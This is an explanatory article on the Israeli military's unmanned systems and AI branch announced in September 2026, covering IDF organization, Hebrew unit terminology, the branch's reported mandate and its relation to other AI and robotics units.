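# The Israeli military's branch for unmanned systems and AI, announced in September 2026

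## Background: the Israeli military, unmanned systems and military AI

On 8 September 2026 Lt. Gen. Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), announced a new military branch for unmanned systems and artificial intelligence in a speech to graduating naval officers in Haifa. According to JNS's *IDF to launch new branch dedicated to AI, unmanned systems* (2026), he had ordered the inauguration for Hanukkah, which in 2026 begins on the evening of 4 December. Two days before the festival, Sky News Arabia's *الجيش الإسرائيلي يستعد لإنشاء قيادة عسكرية لشعبة "الفضاء* (2026) described the branch as still being set up.

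### How the IDF is organized

The IDF is a single force commanded by the chief of staff, its only serving lieutenant general, who answers to the minister of defense, a politician. The chief of staff works with the General Staff, the supreme command, which is headquartered in Tel Aviv. An older guide to Israel's security agencies from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the General Staff's work as organization, training, and planning and executing operations. Under IDF doctrine, as stated in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of governments' policy documents, the chief of staff commands every campaign, and the General Staff may not delegate its overall responsibility to any lower command.

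The IDF has three arms, or services: the ground forces, the air force and the navy. Within the ground forces, each corps is responsible for one kind of soldier, such as infantry, armored troops, artillery troops or combat engineers. The General Staff has directorates that each handle one function for the entire military, such as operations, intelligence, planning, personnel, or communications and cyber defense. The regional commands are the Northern, Central and Southern Commands, which are each responsible for a stretch of territory and its borders, and the Home Front Command, which is responsible for civil defense.

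In the Israeli military, the body that trains and equips soldiers is often not the one that commands them in battle. An infantry brigade belongs administratively to the Infantry Corps, but in a war in Gaza it takes its orders from the Southern Command. The ground forces' headquarters builds the army, a job Israeli officers call force-building, while the General Staff is the supreme operational headquarters for fighting on land. The IDF plans force-building several years at a time, and the current multiyear plan is called Hoshen. Because force-building and command are often separate, a chief of staff who gives a new body "responsibility" for a field could mean that it will write doctrine and train operators, command them in combat, or both.

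Until now the IDF has divided its unmanned vehicles and AI among the ground forces, the air force and the navy, according to L'Orient Today's *Israeli army to launch 'unmanned systems and AI' branch*. *ЦАХАЛ создает войска искусственного интеллекта и роботов* (2026), from the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, reports that the new branch is meant to bring them under one structure.

### The Defense Ministry, and a common confusion

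The Ministry of Defense is a separate, civilian body that pays for research and buys much of what the IDF uses. Its senior official, the director general, works under the minister and is outside the military chain of command. The ministry's Directorate of Defense Research and Development (DDR&D), which Israelis know by the acronym MAFAT, is responsible for research. In December 2024, for example, DDR&D completed several contracts worth about $40 million with the Israeli arms maker Elbit Systems to supply the IDF with drones and autonomous systems (Janes, 2025).

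The two bodies are still closely linked. The General Staff's Planning Directorate also does planning work for the ministry, and the director general and the head of DDR&D both belong to the General Staff's forum of senior officers. The last three directors general, Amir Eshel, Zamir and Amir Baram, were all former major generals when they took the post. The minister, in turn, must approve the IDF's choices for senior posts.

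People mix up two organizations with similar names partly because Zamir introduced both. He became director general of the Ministry of Defense in February 2023 (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Maj. Gen. (ret.) Eyal Zamir Appointed as the New Director General*, 2023). On 31 December 2024, still in that civilian post, he inaugurated the AI and Autonomy Administration, a new office inside DDR&D (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration*, 2025). Two days later, the trade outlet Defense News described it as "a new office at the Ministry of Defense" (Greenberg, *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research*, 2025). Zamir returned to uniform as chief of staff in March 2025 (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Defense Minister Katz Congratulates Lt. Gen. Eyal Zamir on Appointment*, 2025) and announced the IDF's branch eighteen months later.

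The "hub" of January 2025 is therefore a ministry research office, while the branch announced in September 2026 is a military body. The Administration's founding statement makes the two easier to confuse because it gives the office a role in "force build-up" for all the military branches and describes it as a partnership with the IDF. CTech's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare* is one of the few news reports to cover both and distinguish between them. It calls Yaron Sarig, the Administration's head, the head of the "AI and Autonomy PEO", which is another English name for the same ministry office. PEO is an American abbreviation for "program executive office".

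### Branch, corps, division, brigade

English-language reports of the September announcement mostly settled on "branch". JNS, CTech and The JC all use it. But "branch" has no single Hebrew counterpart, and the IDF's own English is no more consistent. The IDF's *Operations Directorate*, an older page on its website, describes that directorate as "a branch of the General Staff" and then, a few lines later, mentions "the various branches of the IDF", apparently meaning the services. These are the Hebrew words behind the English ones:

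| Hebrew | What it is | Usual English | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zroa* (זרוע) | A whole service | Arm, branch | *Zroa ha-Yabasha*, the ground forces |
| *heil* (חיל) | A professional body for one kind of soldier | Corps, branch | *Heil ha-Shiryon*, the Armored Corps |
| *agaf* (אגף) | A department of the General Staff | Directorate, branch | *Agaf ha-Tikhnun*, the Planning Directorate |
| *pikud* (פיקוד) | A territorial command | Command | *Pikud ha-Darom*, the Southern Command |
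| *ugda* (אוגדה) | A combat formation of several brigades | Division | The Judea and Samaria Division, in the West Bank |
| *hativa* (חטיבה) | A combat brigade, or a section of a headquarters | Brigade, division | *Hativat ha-Tikhnun*, the ground forces' Planning Division |

*Hativa* is the hardest term to translate. In the field it means a brigade, one level below the *ugda*, according to Balagan's *Israeli / Hebrew Terms for Military Formations*, a hobbyist's glossary. In a headquarters it means a staff section, and translators have to choose between "division", which suggests a force of ten thousand soldiers, and "brigade", which suggests a tank unit. For example, the IDF announced a space unit in October 2026 that has been given two English names. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Israel unveils new IDF ‘Space Force’ to prepare for warfare beyond Earth*, calls it a "Space Brigade" and explains that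 it is a specialized unit of the Planning Directorate, unlike a combat brigade. Six weeks later, The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'* calls it the "space branch". Both names are very probably translations of *hativa*.

Israelis use the word *heil* for bodies at different levels of the military. The Armored Corps is a *heil* and ranks below the ground forces, which are a *zroa*. But the air force and navy, which are full services, are also commonly called *Heil ha-Avir* and *Heil ha-Yam*.

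Reporters accordingly placed Zamir's planned body on at least two different levels of the military hierarchy. On 29 June 2026, the news site Walla's *הרמטכ"ל* (2026), a news flash about a coming corps for "robotics and drones", used the word *heil*. JNS's *Zamir* (2026) then called it a "General Staff organizational structure", and by 5 August Walla's *הרמטכ"ל מקדם את זרוע הרובוטים בצה"ל* (2026) used *zroa*. After the announcement, NEWSru.co.il called it a *rod voisk*, the Russian term for a combat arm such as tanks or artillery, which ranks below a service, while L'Orient Today called it a "fourth branch" next to the ground forces, air force and navy.

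Several other new bodies have names close enough to mislead:

- A corps against low-flying drones. The Jerusalem Post's *New IDF corps to be established to counter low-altitude drone threats* describes a plan by the ground forces' commander, Maj. Gen. Nadav Lotan, to build it from five infantry battalions that already guard the borders with Jordan and Egypt and the West Bank barrier. Its job is defending against drones, and it is a separate project from the branch.
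- An "AI division" in the communications and cyber defense directorate. The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION* (2026), from a small American outlet, lists it alongside the branch as a separate unit. "Division" here is probably *hativa* again.
- A "robotics brigade", which Ben Kimon's article mentions in its subheading. This could be the branch under another English name or a different unit.

### Unmanned, automated and autonomous

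An unmanned system is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard. There are three main possibilities for who or what steers it.

A person steers a remote-controlled vehicle the whole time, over a radio link or a cable. The IDF has loaded remote-controlled armored vehicles with explosives and used them as bombs in Gaza and Lebanon.

Automation means that a machine follows a fixed rule. For example, many drones are programmed to fly back to their launch point when they lose the radio signal, and they will do so even if the launch point is under fire.

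A person gives an autonomous machine a goal, and the machine works out the steps from what its sensors pick up. For example, a small drone sent to search a house is navigating autonomously if it finds its own way from room to room and turns back at a blocked stairwell. The line between autonomy and automation is blurry, since autonomous software also consists of rules. In practice, they differ in how well the operator can predict what the machine will do next.

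Autonomy describes particular tasks more than whole machines. A drone inside a house may fly itself while a soldier outside makes every decision about shooting, so the term "autonomous drone" is of little use in identifying who chooses the targets. Autonomy also does not require artificial intelligence in the current sense of software that has learned from data. For example, a missile can home in on radar signals without machine learning.

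Officials do not always distinguish unmanned systems from autonomous ones. Zamir did in December 2024, when he described future combat units with both unmanned systems and "autonomous units capable of making independent decisions", according to CTech's *Israel will deploy units combining human fighters with autonomous tools*. The September 2026 announcement is less clear. In it, Zamir said unmanned systems would work alongside crewed combat teams, which militaries call manned-unmanned teaming, or "in independent missions". NEWSru.co.il translated the last phrase as "autonomous missions". CTech took it to mean that the systems can operate without human combat teams, which is a much weaker claim. A drone flying alone under a remote pilot's control would be on an independent mission in that sense, but it would have no autonomy.

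### Software that advises and weapons that act

Much military AI is software that is not built into a moving machine. Decision-support systems propose targets, plans or priorities for a person to accept or reject. The best-known Israeli example is Lavender, which the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call exposed in April 2024. According to L'Orient Today's summary of their investigation, Lavender used machine learning to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It produced lists, while people and aircraft carried out the bombing.

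A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into the target. Some models wait for an operator to pick the target, and others can pick one themselves. At least on paper, a person had to check the targets on Lavender's list for errors before a strike, but there may be no such check when a munition selects its own target.

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire on it and firing. A system has a human "in the loop" if a person must approve each use of force, and a human "on the loop" if it can act by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Air defense is the usual example of a human on the loop, because incoming rockets may leave only seconds to react.

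If the operator does nothing, perhaps because of distraction or a lost connection, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop does.

Neither phrase indicates how much thought the person gives the decision. Lavender's use met the definition of a human in the loop given above, but intelligence sources told +972 and Local Call that for many lower-level targets the human check on its output took a few seconds, and sometimes amounted to confirming that the target was male.

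## The September 2026 decision and the branch's mandate

Zamir had talked publicly about the new body for ten weeks before he announced it in Haifa. In that time its name changed, AI was added to robots and drones in its description, and he went from stating an intention to issuing a formal order.

### From a robotics corps to a branch

On 29 June 2026, Walla reported in a news flash that Zamir had said the IDF would form a corps for robotics and drones. The headline did not mention AI. On 8 July, according to JNS, he said at the National Security College graduation that the military would soon finalize a General Staff structure for robotics, drones and AI. He also said he wanted the IDF to lead the world in unmanned systems, for attack as well as defense.

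In early August Zamir gathered the General Staff Forum, the military's most senior officers, to discuss force-building. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir holds meeting with General Staff Forum on building IDF*, he told them that the IDF had to plan at least three years ahead and adjust its budgets accordingly. The discussion was classified, but Walla published some details on 5 August. Zamir put robots and autonomous systems at the center of the discussion, in the air and on land, and "in the future" at sea. The branch was therefore part of a larger plan that also included conventional growth, with new divisions and brigades, a larger reserve force and more fighter jets.

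Zamir made the formal decision in the week before the Haifa speech, probably between 30 August and 5 September, since the Israeli week starts on Sunday. According to NEWSru.co.il, he said he had signed an order creating the new force. CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli business daily Calcalist, reported him saying only that the plans were final, while JNS reported him saying he had "finalized the establishment" of the branch. A signed order is the stronger claim because the staff must carry it out, while a final plan may still need an order. The IDF has not published the text of any order.

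Zamir discussed the branch in a speech on 8 September to the 153rd graduating class of naval officers. He also told the graduates that INS Drakon, Israel's sixth submarine, was days away from Haifa, and Walla mentioned the submarine in its headline. In August, maritime robots had been left for later, but in Haifa Zamir named them first, ahead of land and air robots, and said the navy would take in advanced autonomous systems both above and below the surface. He may have brought the naval part of the plan forward, or he may only have adapted the speech to a naval audience.

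### How the reports word the mandate

The press reports of the speech are very probably based on a single text. JNS cites an IDF statement, and CTech, L'Orient Today and NEWSru.co.il all quote the same sentences from Zamir, with NEWSru.co.il translating them into Russian. The outlets paraphrase the text differently, and because outsiders know the mandate almost entirely from these few lines, small differences in wording can change what the branch appears to be for.

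| Outlet | What the branch will do | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| JNS | "Develop" robotic systems for sea, land and air | Inauguration on Hanukkah |
| CTech | Be "responsible" for the field; "develop" and "oversee" robotic capabilities | Inauguration by early December |
| NEWSru.co.il | Be responsible for the field and develop robotic capabilities | Launch ceremony on Hanukkah |
| L'Orient Today | No task of its own; robotic capabilities "will be developed" | Operating by early December |
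| The JC | "Oversee the development and deployment" of robotic systems | "Up and running" by early December |

They agree that the branch will cover land, air and sea, and that its machines will work either beside crewed units or on independent missions.

The news reports are less clear about who will develop the robots. L'Orient Today quotes Zamir in English as saying that "maritime, land and aerial robotic capabilities will be developed", without saying by whom. JNS, NEWSru.co.il and Walla report that the branch will develop them. CTech does too in the summary under its headline, but the article later says "the military" will. The difference matters because the Defense Ministry's Administration already has research and development in its mandate. If the branch does no engineering, it would work out what soldiers need, and the Administration and private companies would build it.

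JNS also writes of robotic "systems" where most other reports write "capabilities". Developing a system is mainly engineering, but in military usage a capability also includes the people trained to operate the system, the tactics they follow and the workshops that repair it. Walla's Hebrew report uses the equivalent of "capabilities". If that word is closer to Zamir's Hebrew, the branch's main job is force-building.

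### Would the branch command units in combat?

NEWSru.co.il quotes Zamir as saying that the branch "will be responsible" for a rapidly developing field. Of the verbs used to describe what the branch will do, only this one is his own. In the Israeli military, it could mean either building forces or commanding them.

"Develop" does not imply command, since the ground forces' headquarters also develops units that the regional commands lead in war.

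CTech and The JC both use the word "oversee", though neither presents it as a quotation. The word doesn't show that the branch will command units in combat, because a directorate of the General Staff can set standards for units across the military, and inspect them, without the authority to order them into battle.

"Deploy" comes closest to command, but it has the weakest support. Only The JC uses it, in a short newsletter item from the day after the speech. The item is so similar to CTech's report, including the phrase "autonomous warfare", that it may be a summary of that report with "deploy" added. The word can also mean either sending forces somewhere to fight or bringing equipment into service. The second meaning better fits NEWSru.co.il's report, which says the branch should speed up *vnedrenie*, a Russian word for introducing or adopting something, in every theater of operations.

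Zamir's phrase about independent missions describes the machines and does not specify which part of the military they would belong to. A drone on an independent mission could belong to an infantry battalion, an air force squadron or the branch.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that the existing services will keep commanding many of the robots. Zamir said in Haifa that the navy would incorporate autonomous vessels, so the navy will probably operate them. In November, the IDF announced two new "reconnaissance-strike" battalions that will specialize in drones, robots, observation equipment and precision-guided weapons. They would have been obvious candidates for the branch if it were going to command the IDF's robot units, but the IDF placed them in two infantry brigades, Golani and Nahal, according to The Yeshiva World's *DRONE WARFARE UPGRADE*. Golani's will be its 11th Battalion, named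 Alon, and will join the brigade's three existing battalions.

So the branch will more likely build and equip forces than command most of them in battle. It could do some of both, for example by setting standards for every drone unit in the IDF while keeping a few specialized units of its own.

### What "AI" means in the branch's name

Every task in the stated mandate involves robots. None of the reports mentions a task involving software that doesn't run robots, such as the decision-support systems that propose targets. This is odd for a branch with artificial intelligence in its name, and there are at least two possible explanations. "AI" may refer only to the software that steers and coordinates unmanned systems, or the branch may have a wider role in military AI that Zamir did not describe to an audience of naval officers.

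The first explanation fits the name's early history, since the body began in June as a corps for robotics and drones. It also fits the IDF's decision to put a separate AI division in its communications and cyber defense directorate. But neither fact rules out the second explanation, and it is too early to say whether the branch will run targeting software like Lavender.

### October to December

In October the IDF appointed a commander for another new body, its space unit. He previously headed Unit 9900 of the Military Intelligence Directorate, according to i24NEWS's *IDF appoints first space brigade commander as Israel expands military space capabilities* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *IDF EXPANSION* adds that he is a brigadier general whom the IDF identifies only by the Hebrew initial Shin, and that Zamir approved his appointment as one of a series. Reports of these appointments did not mention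 one for the unmanned systems branch.

On 2 November Zamir spoke at a forum on adopting AI at the IDF's new communications and technology campus in Be'er Sheva. The General Staff and the brigade commanders attended. The Yeshiva World reports that the officers learned how the IDF could build AI into defensive and offensive systems and use it to analyze information and speed up decisions. Zamir warned them that commanders who could not make full use of technology would fail in their missions. He also presented his vision of crewed units fighting alongside unmanned systems, which the IDF is pursuing under the Hoshen plan.

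Coverage of this forum is a likely source of wrong dates. The Yeshiva World's headline has Zamir unveiling the branch on 2 November, eight weeks after he announced it, and the article says that the IDF "has set up" the branch. A news flash on the same speech for the Israeli site ynet, *הרמטכ"ל על הטמעת ה-AI בצבא* (Ben Kimon, 2026), quotes several of the same lines but does not mention the branch. A month later, Sky News Arabia still described "efforts to establish" it. "Has set up" and "efforts to establish" could both be accurate. If Zamir signed an order in early September, the branch has existed on paper since then, though it may still have had no headquarters or soldiers by December.

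Zamir returned to the subject on 2 December at a defense technology conference at Tel Aviv University, where, according to The Jerusalem Post, he said he had already announced new branches for AI, robotics and space. He said the space unit would eventually become an independent command, and that a major general would represent it on the General Staff alongside the heads of the air force, the navy and the ground forces. The Jerusalem Post reports no similar promise for the unmanned systems branch and gives no launch date or commander for it.

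### The inauguration and the election

The IDF can meet Zamir's deadline by inaugurating the branch at any time during Hanukkah, which in 2026 runs from the evening of Friday 4 December to Saturday 12 December. No report of a ceremony had appeared by 5 December. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the first night and day of the festival fell on the Sabbath, when the IDF would be unlikely to hold one. The first working day of Hanukkah is Sunday 6 December.

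An inauguration also would not show how much of the branch exists. The JC expected it to be "up and running" by early December, and L'Orient Today expected it to begin operating by then, but JNS, CTech and NEWSru.co.il mention only an inauguration or a ceremony. The IDF can hold a ceremony as soon as it has a commander and a small staff. To run the field across three services, the branch would also need money, trained people and some authority over units that now answer to other generals.

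Zamir announced the branch during an Israeli election campaign, with the vote due in the autumn. None of the reports connects the branch's timetable to the vote, and no outlet appears to have reported a postponement. In The Jerusalem Post's report of his remarks on 2 December, Zamir does not mention the election.

An election could still affect the branch indirectly. The minister of defense must approve the IDF's choices for senior posts, so a change of minister could delay the choice of a commander. A new government could also revise the defense budget. But the IDF appointed a space commander that same autumn, so the election alone probably does not explain why the branch's commander is still unknown.

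### What the IDF has not disclosed

As of 5 December 2026, the following basic facts about the branch do not appear to be public.

- Its commander. Neither a name nor a rank has appeared in the press. Secrecy about names is not a full explanation, since the IDF announced its space commander under an initial. The rank would be informative even without the name, because a major general would suggest a body on the level of the services and a brigadier general something smaller.
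- Its size. There is no figure for soldiers, civilian staff or machines. Yaron Sarig, the head of the ministry's Administration, said in December 2025 that Israel's war had involved tens of thousands of autonomous systems, according to CTech. His number covers the battlefield as a whole, and it would be a mistake to read it as the size of the branch.
- Its budget. Zamir's instruction in August to adjust budgets applied to the military's plans in general. The reports do not say how much the branch will receive, or whether the money will be new or come from the existing services.
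- The units it will take over. The IDF has not named any. This is probably the most important gap, since the branch could absorb the air force's drone squadrons, a few experimental ground units or nothing at all. NEWSru.co.il writes that the branch should unite the field under one structure, but a common headquarters for standards and training would fit that description as well as a transfer of squadrons would.
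- Its doctrine. Zamir has said that unmanned systems will fight beside crewed units or on missions of their own. He has not said who will control them in a mixed unit, what they may do if they lose contact with their operators, or whether a person must approve each use of force.

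## Where the branch sits in the Israeli military

The IDF does not appear to have published the branch's official Hebrew name, the rank of its commander or the body it will report to. Any one of these would show roughly how much power the branch will have. Without them, the best evidence is the wording of the press reports and the way the IDF has set up similar bodies.

### Arm, corps or something smaller

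L'Orient Today ranks the branch higher than most outlets do, calling it a fourth branch alongside the ground forces, air force and navy. It cites Israeli media in general and is probably translating *zroa*, the Hebrew word for a whole service. Walla used *zroa* in August and again on the day of the Haifa speech, in a headline about a new *zroa* for unmanned vehicles and AI. Neither use was in a quotation from Zamir.

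The English-language reports don't settle whether the branch is a corps. CTech, for example, puts "unmanned systems and artificial intelligence" in quotation marks but leaves "branch" outside them. NEWSru.co.il quotes Zamir, in Russian translation, calling the new body the *voiska* of unmanned vehicles, robots and artificial intelligence. *Voiska* means troops, and Russian speakers use it for corps, as in *tankovye voiska* for armored troops. This is only weak evidence for a corps, because they also call the ground forces *sukhoputnye voiska*.

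The closest indication of whom the branch would report to is a July JNS report on Zamir's plan for a "General Staff organizational structure". Such a body would be outside the three services, which makes sense if it is to cover land, air and sea. It could still be a corps, since the Intelligence Corps belongs to the Military Intelligence Directorate rather than the ground forces. Walla's June headline about a *heil*, or corps, and JNS's phrase from nine days later may therefore describe the same plan.

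The branch's level in the military hierarchy affects its budget and authority. The last column of this table is an inference from how existing bodies work, because no official has described the branch's powers.

| If the branch is | Existing example | Rank of its head | What it would probably mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arm (*zroa*) | The air force | Major general | Its own share of the multiyear plan, and its own bases, schools and units |
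| A General Staff directorate (*agaf*) | Communications and cyber defense | Major general | Its own budget and the power to set rules for all the services, but few combat units |
| A corps (*heil*) | The Artillery Corps | Brigadier general | Responsibility for training and doctrine, with a budget that a larger body sets |
| A division of a directorate (*hativa*) | The Space Brigade | Brigadier general | A coordinating role, with money and authority borrowed from the directorate |

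The rank of the new branch's head matters because IDF bodies compete for money and people, and their commanders argue on their behalf. An Israel National News report on a wartime graduation of drone operators lists Maj. Gen. Tomer Bar, then the air force's commander, and Brig. Gen. Yair Nathans, the chief artillery officer. Suppose the head of the new branch wanted the air force and the artillery to use the same control station for their drones. A major general could argue the point with the air force's commander as an equal, while a brigadier general would probably need Zamir or the head of a directorate to give the order.

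The branch will more likely start under a brigadier general who answers to the General Staff than as a full fourth service. A new service would need a major general, and the press would probably have reported such a senior appointment by December. It is less surprising that no brigadier general has been reported, because the IDF fills those posts in batches. *IDF approves wave of senior appointments* (Kempinski, 2026) lists one batch from 13 July, mostly division commanders and staff officers, with nobody for the branch. But Zamir had said only five days earlier that the military would soon finalize the structure, so the post may not have existed yet.

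### Who had the robots and the software before

The three services shared the field of unmanned systems and AI, as L'Orient Today reports, but several General Staff directorates also have robots or AI, and more than one body within the ground forces has its own.

The air force flies drones from regular squadrons. Israel National News reports that 33 operators joined the air force's unmanned aircraft unit after a seven-month course. They flew missions with those squadrons during the course. The unit gathers intelligence, carries out targeted killings and watches over troops on the ground.

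The Artillery Corps has its own drone units. In another speech to graduating operators, Brig. Gen. Neri Horowitz said that remotely piloted aircraft took part in nearly every operation and that the corps had set up an additional unit to fly them. The chief artillery officer probably attended the air force's graduation because its course also trains artillery operators. If so, one service already trains drone crews for another without a new branch.

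On the ground, the Technology and Logistics Directorate, which equips and supplies the military, has a robotics unit. The IDF also built the Multidimensional Unit to try out new ways of fighting. Janes reported that in the unit's first exercise, completed in July 2020, soldiers practiced storming a building with an unmanned ground vehicle. The unit had worked out its methods with the air force and other parts of the IDF.

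The navy has unmanned vessels and, as Zamir said in Haifa, will take in more autonomous systems.

Most of the software is in other parts of the military. The Military Intelligence Directorate's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, has been central to developing AI for surveillance and pattern recognition, according to Egozi in *New AI Division In IDF*. The Jerusalem Post describes Matzpen, a unit in the communications and cyber defense directorate, as the one most responsible for spreading AI and "big data" through the military. Matzpen's commander, Col. Rotem Beshi, says the unit also manages LOCHEM, the system that handled the planning of Israel's air attacks on Iran.

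Zamir has been strengthening some of these units while planning the branch. The Jerusalem Post reports that at the August General Staff meeting where he argued for a branch for autonomous systems, he also decided to keep the Multidimensional Unit and expand it into a "technological engine for the entire IDF". The logistics directorate's robotics unit was told to increase purchases and speed up development with the Defense Ministry.

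With these decisions, Zamir may have been building up units that he intended to move into the branch later, or he may have expected them to stay where they were, with the branch coordinating them. The Multidimensional Unit's role as a technological engine for the entire IDF is close to what the branch itself is supposed to do. If the unit stays outside the branch, the two will need to agree on who tests new robots and who decides whether to adopt them.

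### The AI division, the spectrum division and Alumot

The communications and cyber defense directorate reorganized in January 2026, eight months before the Haifa speech. Ynetnews' *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'* reports that the reorganization left the directorate with five operational divisions, three of them new, and closed Lotem, which had been the IDF's main software unit.

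The AI division is called Bina, Hebrew for "intelligence", and a brigadier general known as B. commands it. Bina took over most of the units that already worked on AI, including Matzpen, the computing unit Mamram, an AI center of excellence and the school that trains the military's programmers. Maj. Gen. Aviad Dagan, the head of the directorate, said the aim was to turn "one soldier into a hundred fighters". One of the directorate's recent tools transcribes all IDF radio traffic in real time and stores it in a database, so a brigade commander can ask the software a question instead of waiting for a status report.

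Bina also has a new unit made up largely of reservists from Israeli technology companies, according to Egozi. During the recent wars, commanders had noticed that these engineers could solve problems in days that regular units had struggled with for months.

Bina will probably build the software that commanders and staff officers use, while the branch takes responsibility for machines that move. This boundary will be hard to draw in practice, because a drone that can recognize a truck in its own video needs a trained model, and after January most of the IDF personnel who can train one work in Bina. Egozi's headline credits Bina with "autonomous combat systems", although the article lists its fields as big data, AI, cloud computing and operational software. If the branch doesn't hire its own AI engineers, it will depend on Bina or private companies for much of its AI.

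Brig. Gen. Racheli Dembinsky commands the spectrum division, Sphera, which is responsible for advanced communications on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Spectrum here means radio frequencies, which most remote-controlled machines need. Sphera includes the Spectrum Warfare Center, which brought down about a quarter of the drones launched at Israel over two years, according to Ynetnews. Jamming an enemy drone can also cut the link to a friendly one on a nearby frequency, so the branch and Sphera would have to coordinate closely.

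The IDF unveiled another unit, Alumot, some time after Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iran. The Jerusalem Post's report calls it a "cyber defense division", but both the IDF's statement and Dagan call it a unit, so it is probably smaller than Bina or Sphera. It combines combat soldiers with technology workers, information researchers and AI experts. Dagan said it would give frontline soldiers access to the military's information and AI capabilities. Its work therefore overlaps with the branch's where a combat unit needs AI, but the report mentions no role for it in robotics.

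The branch itself is probably not part of this directorate, since the tasks Zamir gave the branch are about robots and the directorate's are about networks and software. However, on 2 November The Yeshiva World listed the branch, the AI division and the spectrum division in a single sentence that ends "within its communications and cyber defense directorate", which could apply to all three or only to the two divisions.

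### The robotics division of October

On Monday 19 October Zamir chaired a meeting on senior appointments that also approved several new units. Ben Kimon's Hebrew report for ynet uses one plural noun, *hativot*, for both the space and robotics bodies, which confirms that "brigade" and "division" in the English reports translate the same word. The report also uses that word for the 500th Brigade, a tank formation that the IDF disbanded in 2003 and is now reviving. The robotics body could therefore be a headquarters section, like the space unit, or a fighting force, like the tank brigade.

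The Yeshiva World places the Robotics Division under the Depth Corps, a headquarters for operations far inside enemy territory. Despite its English name, the Depth Corps is not a professional corps like armor or artillery. The article doesn't mention the branch that Zamir had announced six weeks earlier.

The sources do not show whether the robotics division is part of the branch. There are three main possibilities:

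- It is the branch, under a shorter name. The timing fits, because the IDF would have needed to start filling posts in October to open the branch at Hanukkah. But the name leaves out AI, and the Depth Corps would be an odd parent for a body that also covers the navy's vessels.
- It is a component of the branch, perhaps the land section. Nothing in the reports contradicts this, but nothing supports it directly either.
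- It is a separate unit that uses robots in raids and other distant operations. This fits the Depth Corps best, since robots could go where Israel would hesitate to send soldiers.

If The Yeshiva World is right about the Depth Corps, a separate unit is the most likely of the three possibilities. But only The Yeshiva World appears to have reported this detail, and it is a small outlet that is also unclear about when the branch was created. If the branch had a different parent body, such as the Planning Directorate, the robotics division would seem much more likely to be the branch or its core.

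### What the Space Brigade suggests

The Space Brigade is the best comparison for the branch, because Zamir created both within weeks of each other and the IDF has explained the space unit in more detail. Ben Kimon reports that two lieutenant colonels will head departments under the Space Brigade's brigadier general and be promoted to colonel.

Its job is mostly force-building. It will coordinate the development and use of space systems, lead professional training and turn space operations into a military specialty. It will also bring technological development, operational requirements and long-term planning together in one place.

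The space unit, too, is entering a field where other units already work. The Yeshiva World notes that the air force has until now been responsible for satellite launches and ballistic missile defense, while Military Intelligence's Unit 9900 has operated the reconnaissance satellites in orbit. Neither article reports that the air force or Unit 9900 will hand over its satellites, launchers or crews. Yet Ben Kimon writes that the new unit is meant to consolidate space activities in a dedicated framework, much as NEWSru.co.il describes the branch as uniting its field under one structure. The space unit is a section of a directorate under a brigadier general, so the similar description of the branch doesn't show that it will be a large service with its own drone squadrons.

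The IDF also plans to start with a small space unit, which Zamir wants to grow into a higher command, as Sky News Arabia also reported. The reports of his speech mention no such goal for the branch. The branch may already be starting at that higher level, or Zamir may not have decided how far it should grow. The second explanation is somewhat more likely because the branch has no known commander.

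Israel has few satellites, and two organizations ran most of its military space work. The branch's task could be harder, because drones and robots are spread across infantry battalions, artillery units, air force squadrons and the navy, and centralizing them would affect many more commanders. Other countries that have created separate drone forces have faced the same problem.

### The place of these bodies in Hoshen

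Hoshen, the multiyear plan, determines what the IDF will build and buy. Ben Kimon explicitly links the Space Brigade to it. Hoshen also covers Zamir's vision of mixed crewed and unmanned units, so the branch is very probably part of the plan, although no report mentions a budget line for it. The reports on Bina, Sphera, Alumot and the robotics division do not link them to Hoshen by name.

The Planning Directorate will have a large say in how much money the branch gets, whichever body the branch reports to. The directorate's head, Maj. Gen. Hedi Silberman, told a Defense Ministry conference on 3 December that the IDF had to be ready to fight today while restoring what the war had worn out and building the military it would need in five and ten years. Ben Kimon's ynet report on the conference also covers a future tank, an upgraded armored personnel carrier and the use of robots in combat. The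 branch will have to compete with the armored vehicles for money. Robots that are ready now could help the branch's case for funding, since they would count toward both present readiness and the future force.

### How a battalion would get a ground robot

Suppose an infantry battalion in the Golani Brigade wants a small tracked robot to enter buildings ahead of its soldiers. The example shows which jobs existing organizations are already responsible for and where the branch might fit.

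1. Stating the need. The ground forces' headquarters is known to be responsible for building the army, so the battalion's request would presumably reach it through the brigade. The branch's part is inferred. It would probably collect similar requests from across the IDF and write a single specification, much as the Space Brigade is to bring together operational requirements for space. Without that step, Golani and the paratroopers could end up with two robots that need different batteries and different controllers.

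2. Developing it. The Defense Ministry's AI and Autonomy Administration is known to lead research and development in autonomous systems for all the services, according to the ministry. A private company would probably build the machine. It is also an inference that the Multidimensional Unit would test a prototype and that Bina would help with the software, although both would suit those units' stated roles.

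3. Buying it. The ministry buys much of the IDF's equipment, and the logistics directorate's robotics unit has had orders since August to increase its purchases. Both facts are known, and together they make this the step where the branch has the least obvious role. It might set priorities and leave the contracts to others. If the robotics unit moved into the branch, the branch would gain much more control over what the IDF buys, but no one has announced such a move.

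4. Training the operators. No source says who would do this. The branch is the most plausible choice, because the Space Brigade will lead training in its own field and a common course would let operators move between units. The infantry could also keep the training for itself, especially if the robot is simple enough for any soldier to learn in a few days.

5. Commanding it in combat. Golani's battalions are known to fight under their brigade, which in a war answers to a division and a regional command. The robot would probably follow the same chain, with the battalion commander deciding when to send it into a building. The IDF's decision to put its new reconnaissance-strike battalions inside Golani and Nahal supports this inference. A rarer or more expensive robot might work differently. The branch could keep a few specialist teams and lend them to a battalion for one operation, as engineers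 often work with infantry. The battalion commander would then direct the team during the fighting, and the branch would take it back afterwards.

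## Why the Israeli military wanted a new branch

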